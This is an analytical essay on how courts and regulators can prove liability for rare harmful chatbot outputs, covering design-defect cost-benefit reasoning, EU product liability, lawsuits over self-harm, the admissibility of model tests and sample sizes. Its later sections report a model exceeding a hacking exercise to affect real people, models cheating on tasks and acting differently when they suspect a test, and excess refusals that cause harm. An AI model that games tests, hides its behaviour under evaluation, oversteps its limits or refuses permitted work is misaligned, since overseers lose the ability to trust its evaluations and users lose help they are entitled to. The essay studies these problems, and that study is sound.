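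The design reading also has a weakness, which is that training sets a model's weights through automated trial and error, so nobody designed its tendency to give the harmful answer. But the developer did choose the system prompt, the temperature and the filters, and a claimant can propose a safer choice for each. The design reading works less well if the complaint is that the company tested too little or that its staff failed to monitor how people used the model. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits those complaints better, because the jury then looks at the company's conduct. For most rare outputs, though, the design reading is more convincing, and it requires the two sides to argue about risks and benefits.

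### A thousand failures or five million refusals

Under California's standard jury instruction for these claims, once the claimant proves that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the company loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the potential harm is, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and the cost and disadvantages of that design.

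Suppose a chatbot has one serious failure per million uses, and people use it a billion times a year. The expected number of failures is 1,000. A safer version would reduce this to 100 but would wrongly refuse one harmless request in 200. Since nearly all of the billion requests are harmless, that is about five million refusals. The number of refusals for each failure prevented is

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000-100} \approx 5{,}600$$

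So the safer version is better if one serious failure is worse than about 5,600 wrongful refusals. If each failure is a death, which a jury values at $10 million, and each refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the safer version prevents $9 billion of harm at a cost of $5 million. It would still be better if each refusal cost $1,000. But if each failure only ruins a $500 appliance, the safer version prevents $450,000 of damage for the same $5 million, so the original design is better.

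Some refusals are dangerous. Someone who has swallowed the wrong pills and asks what to do may lose valuable time if the chatbot won't answer. If more than one wrongful refusal in 5,600 leads to harm as serious as the failures cause, the version meant to be safer hurts more people than it protects. Checking this requires finding out what happened to the people it refused.

The result also depends on which alternatives the jury considers. Suppose there is a moderate version as well:

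| Version | Serious failures a year | Wrongful refusals a year | Additional refusals per additional failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 0 | |
| Moderate | 200 | 500,000 | 625 |
| Strict | 100 | 5,000,000 | 45,000 |

A jury that compares only the original and strict versions might decide that the original is acceptable because the strict one refuses too much. If the jury also considers the moderate version, it could reasonably find the original defective.

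The ratio of 5,600 to one would be the same for a chatbot with a thousandth of the users and one failure instead of 1,000. Scale does, however, change the fixed cost per failure prevented. If the safer version costs $20 million to develop, that is about $22,000 for each failure prevented in a year with a billion uses, but about $22 million in a year with a million uses. A large developer therefore has less excuse for not building the safer version.

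The failure rate may also be uncertain. If it is estimated from a single failure in a test of a million outputs, the 95% confidence interval is about 25 to 5,600 failures a year. The number of refusals per prevented failure could then range from about 1,000 to 220,000, even if everyone agrees that the safer version prevents nine out of ten failures.

More testing would narrow that range, but a jury would still have to decide whether a few people should bear severe harm so that millions can avoid an inconvenience. Jurors may find that trade-off especially hard to accept if the people harmed are mostly children and the people inconvenienced are mostly programmers. If the jury accepts the original design, none of the 1,000 injured people can recover for a design defect. If courts treated the failures as manufacturing defects, all 1,000 could claim compensation, even if no safer version existed.

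### How many broken wheels make a defect?

US vehicle recall law offers a way to use the number of failures to judge whether a product is defective. The most useful precedent is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered wheels that had broken on pickup trucks. GM had fitted 810,000 wheels of this type to about 200,000 trucks. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. Its statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures from 707 owners if it had contacted everyone known to have reported a failure.

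GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers. The trial judge had ruled that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. The appeals court rejected both that rule and GM's argument that only failures within its weight limits should count. It held that a part is defective if a "significant" number fail in normal operation, counting failures from the kinds of abuse a manufacturer should expect but not those from ordinary wear.

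A "significant" number of failures meant only more than a trivial number, and the court expected that it would not normally be a substantial percentage of the parts made. Whether a number is significant depends on factors including the failure rate, the rates for comparable parts, and the part's importance to safety. Once the government had shown a significant number of failures in a part meant to last as long as the truck, GM had to prove that gross and unforeseeable abuse had caused them. The court sent the case back because the cause was still in dispute.

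The estimated 1,503 failures are 0.19% of the wheels, almost 1,900 times the chatbot's failure rate of one in a million. But the wheels' rate covers years of driving, while the chatbot's covers a single use. Someone who uses the chatbot ten times a day has a 0.36% chance of at least one serious failure in a year. If the 707 owners had one truck each, they owned about 0.35% of the trucks. So for a regular user, the chatbot's rate can be roughly as bad as the wheels' rate was for a truck owner.

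This doesn't mean the chatbot would be defective in an injury claim. The recall law is meant to warn owners before an accident, and the D.C. Circuit said common-law rules on fault and damages didn't control how to interpret that law. Making the wheels stronger also wouldn't have prevented them from carrying harmless loads, so the case involved no drawback comparable to the five million refusals.

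The court observed in a footnote that the same part could be defective in police cars and not in family cars, because people use them differently. A chatbot could likewise be defective for teenagers in crisis and acceptable for accountants. In the same footnote, the court said that loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds was not "foreseeable", even though a handful of the more than 300,000 owners would probably do it. Among a billion uses, almost any misuse will occur at least once, so a developer shouldn't be liable for a misuse merely because it was bound to happen.

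The government also needs good evidence that the failures occurred. In *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the D.C. Circuit called a case built on circumstantial evidence of failure "starkly different" from one with a record full of broken wheels. Saved conversations that contain the harmful advice are more like the broken wheels, while complaints without logs are more like the circumstantial evidence.

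### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

An injured person often can't explain why a product failed. Under the malfunction doctrine, which many US states accept, the failure itself can be enough evidence of a defect for the case to reach a jury. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the driver may not need to identify the faulty part. Negligence law has a similar rule, called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was careless.

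Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for AI within negligence. The claimant would first show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide or confirming a psychotic user's belief that his mother was plotting to kill him. The judge would then have to let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even if the claimant had no other evidence of it. The jury could still find for the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. In both versions, the claimant would have to prove that the model's behavior caused the injury.

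A court could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. Either definition would spare claimants some of the cost of finding experts, many of whom have worked for AI developers or depend on them for access to models. This approach would also cover models that companies use only internally, whereas product liability generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution.

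Rare outputs are difficult to judge because even a careful developer's model will malfunction occasionally. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. The strength of that inference depends on how much less often careful developers' models fail and what share of use they account for. Suppose careful developers' models fail once in 10 million uses and careless developers' models fail once in a million. If each group accounts for half of all use, 91% of the failures come from careless developers. If careful developers account for 95% of use, only about 34% do.

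These percentages would be the same if both failure rates were 1,000 times lower, so rarity alone doesn't justify rejecting the inference. But the inference gets weaker as the industry becomes more careful. This favors the milder version of the proposal, because it lets the jury compare the developer's safeguards and failure rate with its competitors' before deciding. Under the stronger version, a developer that had adopted the strict design above might have to prove that it was careful in 100 cases a year.

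### The European presumption of a defect

Europe is about to introduce a similar inference by legislation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older products. These are the main articles for rare harmful outputs:

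| Article | Rule | Effect on a claim about a rare output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Software is a product | Makes it much harder to argue that a chatbot isn't one |
| 6 | Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data | Excludes claims that are only about reputation or copyright |
| 7 | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | Foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users matter |
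| 9 | A defendant must disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible | May give the claimant logs and test results |
| 10 | Courts presume a defect in certain situations, including after an "obvious malfunction" | One output may be enough |
| 11 | A company isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time | Doesn't protect a company merely because a failure is rare |

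To use the presumption in Article 10, the claimant must show that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The article sets no minimum frequency. A chatbot that urges a distressed user toward suicide has obviously malfunctioned, even if it does so only once in a million conversations. A slightly wrong drug dose may be obvious only to a pharmacist. In that case, courts must still presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for instance because of the technology's complexity.

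The developer can rebut these presumptions. It might present evidence of a very low failure rate and argue that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot that never fails. The claimant could answer that people are entitled to expect a chatbot never to encourage suicide. The directive doesn't settle this, so the courts will decide whether a low failure rate can rebut the presumption. Pointing to a safer competing model won't be enough to resolve the question, because Article 7 prevents courts from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists.

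Courts also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that deleted its logs under an ordinary retention policy could argue that it has nothing to disclose.

The exemption in Article 11 depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what the company knew. A tester can find a failure that occurs once in a million outputs by sampling about three million similar outputs, though this may be expensive. The exemption also takes account of knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its model can't rely only on what anyone could have discovered by the release date. EU member states may withdraw the exemption for particular categories of products if the public interest justifies it, and may keep existing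 laws that deny it.

### Who could have foreseen it?

Under negligence law, a developer is responsible only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary users can't be expected to predict harmful AI behavior, because AI systems sound human but often don't behave like humans. Developers could foresee much more of it if they spent time and money investigating, but they have little incentive to do so. Rane proposes judging each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew or could have known about the system's tendencies. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them.

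The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, objects that some failures come from behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent". If so, no reasonable precaution would have avoided them, and a negligence claim would fail. Weil therefore favors liability without fault. Ramakrishnan replies that it can be careless to release a model at all if it carries a substantial risk of harmful behavior that nobody can predict.

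Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, accepts that it is extremely hard to foresee exactly how a model will depart from its intended goals, but she would have courts ask only whether the general type of risk was foreseeable. This is reasonable as long as the type is defined narrowly enough. If it is as broad as "a chatbot may give a harmful answer", every failure is foreseeable and the requirement would not rule out any case.

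A more useful test is whether the developer would have known what to check from the description of the risk. "The chatbot may encourage self-harm when a user is in crisis" passes this test. Suppose again that a chatbot fails only people in crisis, in one in 1,000 of their conversations, and that its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester who picks conversations at random needs about 700,000 of them for an even chance of seeing the failure, but a tester who realistically simulates people in crisis needs only about 700. With 3,000 simulated conversations, the chance rises to 95%.

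Rane's argument is convincing for risks like this one, because the developer knows what to test for. It is weaker if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice only when someone has first asked for help with a crossword. No list of known dangers would prompt a tester to try that combination, although the developer might notice the pattern in its logs once the product is in use. Sharkey argues that a developer's duties continue after release, as they do for drug companies, which must keep monitoring their products and warn of newly discovered risks.

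To establish causation, a claimant who proves that the developer tested too little must normally also prove that proper testing would have prevented the injury. Testing an additional 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would have had only a 1% chance of revealing the one-in-a-million failure. Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation when an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happens. A claimant who shows that the developer skipped 3,000 simulated crisis conversations needs this leniency much less, at least if the developer would have acted on the results.

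### What the private suits allege

The suits over chatbots and self-harm have focused more on what the companies did before release than on failure rates. *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The claimants allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI alleged that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which could matter to whether ChatGPT caused his death.

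Several later complaints make similar allegations about testing, according to Ramakrishnan. One concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. It also alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

These allegations are about whether OpenAI rushed and what it knew, so they don't depend on how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm. The length of the testing is a crude measure of its quality. A company can generate millions of outputs in a week, while months of single-question tests could miss a failure that appears only in long conversations with someone in crisis. The most important evidence would be which tests OpenAI skipped and why its staff wanted more time. If they had warned about this particular danger, that would be strong evidence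 that OpenAI knew of it.

In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, and held that the chatbot was a product. The case didn't reach a verdict on any of these questions because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it, together with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

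The Florida ruling doesn't bind the California court hearing the Raine case. In 2023 another California judge held that social media platforms aren't products under the state's law, but let negligence claims continue. If the Raine court takes the same view of chatbots, OpenAI won't have to prove that the benefits of GPT-4o's design outweighed its risks, and the claimants will have to prove that a reasonably careful company would have tested the model for longer or differently.

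## What makes a court accept or discount tests of a model?

A claimant who argues that proper testing would have revealed a fault will usually hire an expert to test the model, and the company will usually have its own tests. In the US, a judge decides whether a jury may hear about either set of tests. The two sides mostly argue about whether a test was sound and whether it was similar enough to the event in dispute.

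### The American rules

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert in federal court must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether a method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often it produces errors.

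Sending a prompt 10,000 times and counting the harmful answers meets these standards fairly well, because the other side can repeat the test. The weak point is usually the step from the count to the conclusion. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. An expert who finds dangerous advice in 2% of answers to invented questions can report that figure, but has no basis for concluding that 2% of the public receives dangerous advice.

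A party that presents an experiment as a re-creation of the disputed event must also show that the conditions were substantially similar. They don't have to be identical, and judges often leave small differences for the other side's lawyers to point out to the jury. An experiment that only illustrates a general principle doesn't have to resemble the event as closely, but judges are wary when a party describes its experiment this way. In *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), a driver said that a part of her car had broken and made her crash. GM had filmed test drives of a car rigged so that the part would come loose. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the film, because it looked so much like the accident that jurors could mistake it for a re-creation.

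A demonstration that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt illustrates a principle, so almost any model will do. A rerun meant to show what a chatbot told a particular man is a re-creation, so it has to meet the stricter requirement.

A similar requirement applies to reports of other incidents. Federal courts in Florida, for example, require that substantially similar conditions caused the other accident and that it didn't happen too long before the one at issue. This can matter in cases like *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driving system on ran through the end of a road in Key Largo while the driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a jury put a third of the blame on Tesla, which owed about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

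On facts like these, a claimant using other crashes to prove a defect would look for cases in which Autopilot was on and failed to stop for a stationary object or the end of a road. A crash during a lane change would prove little about that defect. But courts require less similarity between crashes when a claimant uses them to show that the company had been warned, so a wider range of crashes with inattentive drivers could help prove that Tesla knew people trusted Autopilot too much.

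The same distinction applies to chatbots. If someone sues over a dangerous drug dose, a saved conversation in which the same version gave another user the same dose is a similar incident. A conversation in which an older version encouraged a delusion isn't a similar incident, though it might show that the company knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations. Even 50 similar incidents don't give a failure rate unless we know how many conversations they came from.

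Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, but software can now produce an analysis that no witness vouches for. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability conditions as expert testimony. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Comments closed in February 2026. The draft isn't in force and could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court and Congress also have a say.

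The draft probably wouldn't cover a harmful output, because the claimant offers it as the cause of the harm, not as an analysis for the jury to believe. The draft could cover an AI classifier's finding that 1,000 out of 10 million outputs were harmful, if no expert took responsibility for the finding.

English patent courts step in earlier. A party that wants to rely on an experiment made for the lawsuit must first tell the other side what fact it is meant to prove and how the experiment was done in full, and the other side can ask to see it repeated. In *Mayne Pharma v Debiopharm* (2006), the High Court also required disclosure of the preliminary trials behind such an experiment. This practice would suit tests of language models well. It would have required the Times to disclose its failed prompts at the start.

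### The developer interface and the website

A dispute in the fall of 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on what a test measured. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven AI services answer voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude did worst, with errors in one in three answers, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

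According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface (API), so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the website.

Anthropic's objection is sound in principle. The company says in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that its election safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information, and a test that bypasses those safeguards does not measure what voters see. The nonprofit's reply addresses the objection directly, but its strength depends on how many answers the nonprofit collected on the website. Suppose it found 17 errors in 50 answers through the developer interface and 15 in 50 on the website. The results are comparable, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an error rate about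 14 percentage points lower through the developer interface to one about 22 points higher. With 1,000 answers from each, the interval would extend only about four points either side of the observed difference. A court should ask for the counts from both, collected using the same questions on the same days.

The study is stronger for taking its prompts from real searches, because nobody can say that the researchers invented questions to trip up the chatbots. But people write to chatbots differently than they write to search engines. Someone who types four words into Google may give Claude a paragraph that names their county, and ask a follow-up question if the answer looks odd.

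A court also can't tell from the study how many voters were misled. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week before the election, Anthropic found that 0.51% of US conversations on its website and apps were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). So even if the error rate per answer stayed the same, the share of all conversations containing an election error could have been ten times as high on Election Day, when errors were hardest to correct.

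### Other ways a test can differ from use

A difference between how a model was tested and how it is used matters most when it favors the side that offers the test. If a claimant's expert gets harmful answers from a model without its filters, the company can fairly reply that users might never have seen those answers. The difference matters less when a developer's model passes without its filters, because the model should do at least as well with them, as long as they only block answers.

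Security researchers often test models with safeguards switched off to find out what the models are able to do. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The 95% interval for 9 in 43 is about 10% to 36%, so this behavior wasn't rare in that setup. The result shows how much the safeguards have to stop, but not how often a customer's model would act this way with them on.

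**Another model version** with almost the same name can behave very differently. In one test that tempted models to cheat on a task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took the forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 34%, according to peralice's LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). If the disputed version is no longer available, an expert who tests the current one needs some evidence that the two behave alike on the question in dispute. Matching results from versions released before and after the disputed one would help.

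**Missing conversation history** can raise or lower the measured failure rate, because earlier messages affect the model's answer. If the conversation was saved, the expert can replay it up to the disputed answer and generate many responses from that point. If it wasn't, the expert can test several plausible histories and report the failure rate for each, so the jury can see how much the rate depends on which history it believes.

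### When the model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is probably being tested. A model with this ability may behave better during the test than in use, a problem that doesn't arise when testing bottles or truck wheels.

Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, AISI found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs but suspects a test in 960 of them. The rule of three puts the overall failure rate below 0.3%. But only 40 runs show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound for those is about 7%. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the 7% bound is more relevant, though it applies only if the 40 runs are otherwise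 like real use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the test less reliable only if it changes the model's behavior. It also matters less if the model is just as suspicious of its real users, because the test then matches real use. A court therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes behavior, but there is little good evidence on this. In one experiment, peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A court that saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's rate without the added sentence by a factor of almost five. The results are tentative, according to peralice, and come from a single artificial task and a sentence chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier work, so the effect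 may well be smaller elsewhere.

In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. An automated judge found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the audit in court, because nobody can correct a failure rate for an effect of unknown size.

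Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is only a partial solution, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee a model by reading its reasoning and actions are getting weaker, some faster than AISI had expected. Making the test look like real use is better. The OpenAI simulations that continue real conversations do this quite well, because real users wrote most of what the model sees.

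The closest precedent for a model that behaves differently when tested is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen's engineers installed that software on purpose, but a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so test awareness alone isn't evidence that a developer cheated. A developer that knows its model recognizes tests and still advertises the test result without a warning is in a weaker position.

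Test awareness mostly casts doubt on good results. If a model does something harmful in a test, the developer might argue that the model knew no real people were involved and would have behaved better if they had been. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this argument. In simulated repeats of the hacking incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The rate of harmful behavior could still be higher in the test than with real people.

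Some tests avoid this objection. For example, a test question about a voter registration deadline, copied from a Google search, looks just like a question from a voter.

### Who is able to run the test

Most of the remedies described so far need something only the company has, such as the old version, the hidden instructions or the saved conversations. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things companies have and their opponents often lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Computing power is easy to overlook, but at one cent per prompt, the 250 million prompts in the newspaper litigation would cost $2.5 million. A newspaper chain can perhaps afford that, but an injured customer can't.

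They point out that a court won't order a company to open its system until the claimant shows why access is necessary, which the claimant often can't do without access. Their clearest evidence concerns TrueAllele, the DNA program used against Martell Chubbs. They found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

In the Chubbs case, a California appeals court thought published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. The defense could also point to a similar program, FST, which left out some of the less informative DNA data without its documentation revealing this. The omission later turned out to overstate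 the likelihood of guilt. Experts could find it only because another judge had ordered the release of FST's code.

The count of 21 in 24 shows how courts have treated one program, mostly to the disadvantage of criminal defendants, and it may not predict how they will treat chatbots. Chatbot claimants have one advantage over those defendants, since anyone can send a chatbot prompts and count the answers. They are worse off in another way, because source code reveals very little about a language model's outputs without the weights and the machines to run them.

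Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. An expert who can't see the weights may learn as much from unlimited queries and a large sample of logs. They propose that judges apply a three-part test of relevance, necessity and proportionality before trial. The legal claim sets the baseline for what access a party should have, and the judge considers whether a reasonable alternative would still give the claimant the information while protecting the company's secrets.

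Queries to the real product with its safeguards on would probably be enough to show that a chatbot often gives wrong voting deadlines, but no number of queries can replace the developer's internal reports as evidence that it knew about the errors. Using substitutes is sensible but risky, because the company knows much better than the judge what each substitute would leave out. A thousand wrong deadlines also don't show whether the errors came from outdated training data or a failed web search, which a claimant who has to propose a safer design may need to know.

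### How many records reveal a rare use?

If a court orders a company to hand over logs, the parties still have to agree on how many logs to include. Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic because they say Claude reproduces their song lyrics. In 2025 the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's prompts and outputs the publishers needed. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, argued for a particular way of calculating the sample size and described users' requests for lyrics as a rare event.

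Her declaration cited a real article with the wrong title and authors, because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the reference. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck out the paragraph that relied on it, and in May 2025 she ordered a sample of five million records.

The right size depends on what the sample is for. By the rule of three, an expert needs about $3/r$ records for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of something that happens at a rate $r$. To measure the rate to within a relative margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the number is roughly

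$$n \approx \frac{(1.96/m)^2}{r}$$

| True rate | Records to find at least one case | Records to measure the rate to within 25% | Records to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 615,000 | 3.8 million |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6.1 million | 38 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 61 million | 384 million |

Proving that something happens takes far fewer records than proving how often it happens. Each side can therefore propose a number of records that is correct for its own purpose, and the judge has to decide which purpose the case requires.

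A rare use also differs from a rare output. Suppose a user asks for the publishers' lyrics in one conversation in 100,000, and Claude reproduces them in a tenth of those conversations. Five million records would contain about 50 requests, enough to estimate how often people ask to within about 28%. They would contain only about five reproductions, too few for a good estimate of how often Claude complies. The easiest way to estimate that rate would be to send each of the 50 real requests, as worded, to the same version of Claude several hundred times.

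### Checking one test report

Suppose a mother asked a chatbot app in March what to do after her child missed a dose of medicine. It told her to give a double dose, and the child was hospitalized. She saved the conversation. In September her expert reports that "the chatbot recommends a dangerous double dose in 0.8% of answers", based on 40 dangerous answers out of 5,000. She wants to use this result to prove that the company should have found the fault before March.

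| What to check | What the expert's file shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The saved conversation already proves what the app told her | The test matters only for how easy the fault was to find |
| Version | The expert tested September's version; the company replaced March's in June | The result needs a link to the March version |
| Interface and safeguards | Developer interface, without the app's instructions or filter | The rate in the app may be lower |
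| History | Single questions; she had sent 12 messages | The rate could be higher or lower for her |
| Choice of prompts | 50 questions, 100 answers each; 38 of the 40 dangerous answers came from the question closest to hers | The rate is 38% for that question and 0.04% for the others |
| Labels | A pharmacist read all 60 flagged answers and confirmed 40, but nobody tested how many the classifier missed | The count may be too low |
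| Other runs | An earlier run of 5,000 answers, left out of the report, had one dangerous answer | The jury should hear about both |
| Test awareness | The questions look like a parent's | Little reason for concern |

The judge should probably exclude the 0.8% as an estimate of what parents receive, because it is an average over 50 questions that the expert chose and ran in a setup no parent used. The 38% is more useful to the mother. If the earlier run included the same question, the expert has to explain why the results were so different. If it didn't, the 38% suggests that anyone who had asked this fairly obvious question ten times would very likely have seen the fault.

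The expert can't fix the remaining difference in versions and safeguards alone. If the company has kept the March version, the judge could order it to replay the saved conversation 1,000 times with the app's original instructions and filter, while the mother's expert watches. If the dangerous answer appeared in a third of the runs, the company would struggle to argue that reasonable testing would have missed it. If it appeared once, she would need other evidence that the company should have known.

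## How do regulators act on rare harmful outputs?

A regulator usually doesn't have to prove what a chatbot told one person. It can act because a product exposes the public to a risk, and a failure rate is direct evidence of that risk. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it a year. A man who has lost the record of his conversation can't use that rate to show that he got the advice. But a regulator can use it to estimate that the chatbot will give about 1,000 dangerous answers a year, without identifying anyone who receives them. If the conversations are independent, there is a 95% chance that the number will be between about 940 and 1,060.

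The lottery and blue bus puzzles also matter much less here, because the dispute is about how the model tends to behave rather than what it produced on one occasion.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta hadn't properly assessed the "severity and probability" of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Millions of these advertisements had appeared on users' screens, billions of times in total. The Commission didn't have to prove that any particular user lost money. Meta can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

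Most of these laws require reasonable or proportionate precautions, so a regulator usually has to show what the company could have done and didn't, as well as how often the harmful output occurs.

### Images that are unlawful at any rate

A sexual image of a child is illegal in most countries, even if a model produces one only once in a billion outputs. In January 2026, regulators had to deal with many such images.

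On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users of X, his social network, quickly found that the chatbot would also undress or sexualize real women and children in photographs, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. X first restricted the feature on January 8. It tightened the restrictions on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

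The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had made on X over 11 days. It scaled up the counts from the sample, with each image representing about 231. The last column of this table adds a range that accounts only for sampling error.

| Kind of image | Found in the sample | CCDH's projected total | 95% confidence interval |
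|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized, all ages | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualized, probably of children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,400 |

The sample was large enough for both purposes, although the projections are given to far more digits than a sample of that size supports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is the middle of the range, not a minimum.

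Labeling errors could matter more than sampling error. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify whether each image was sexualized and how old the person looked. If the model mislabeled the adult as a child in one of every 200 sexualized images of adults, about 64 of the 101 images counted as showing children would actually show adults, unless a person then checked them. Any children mislabeled as adults would make the true number higher.

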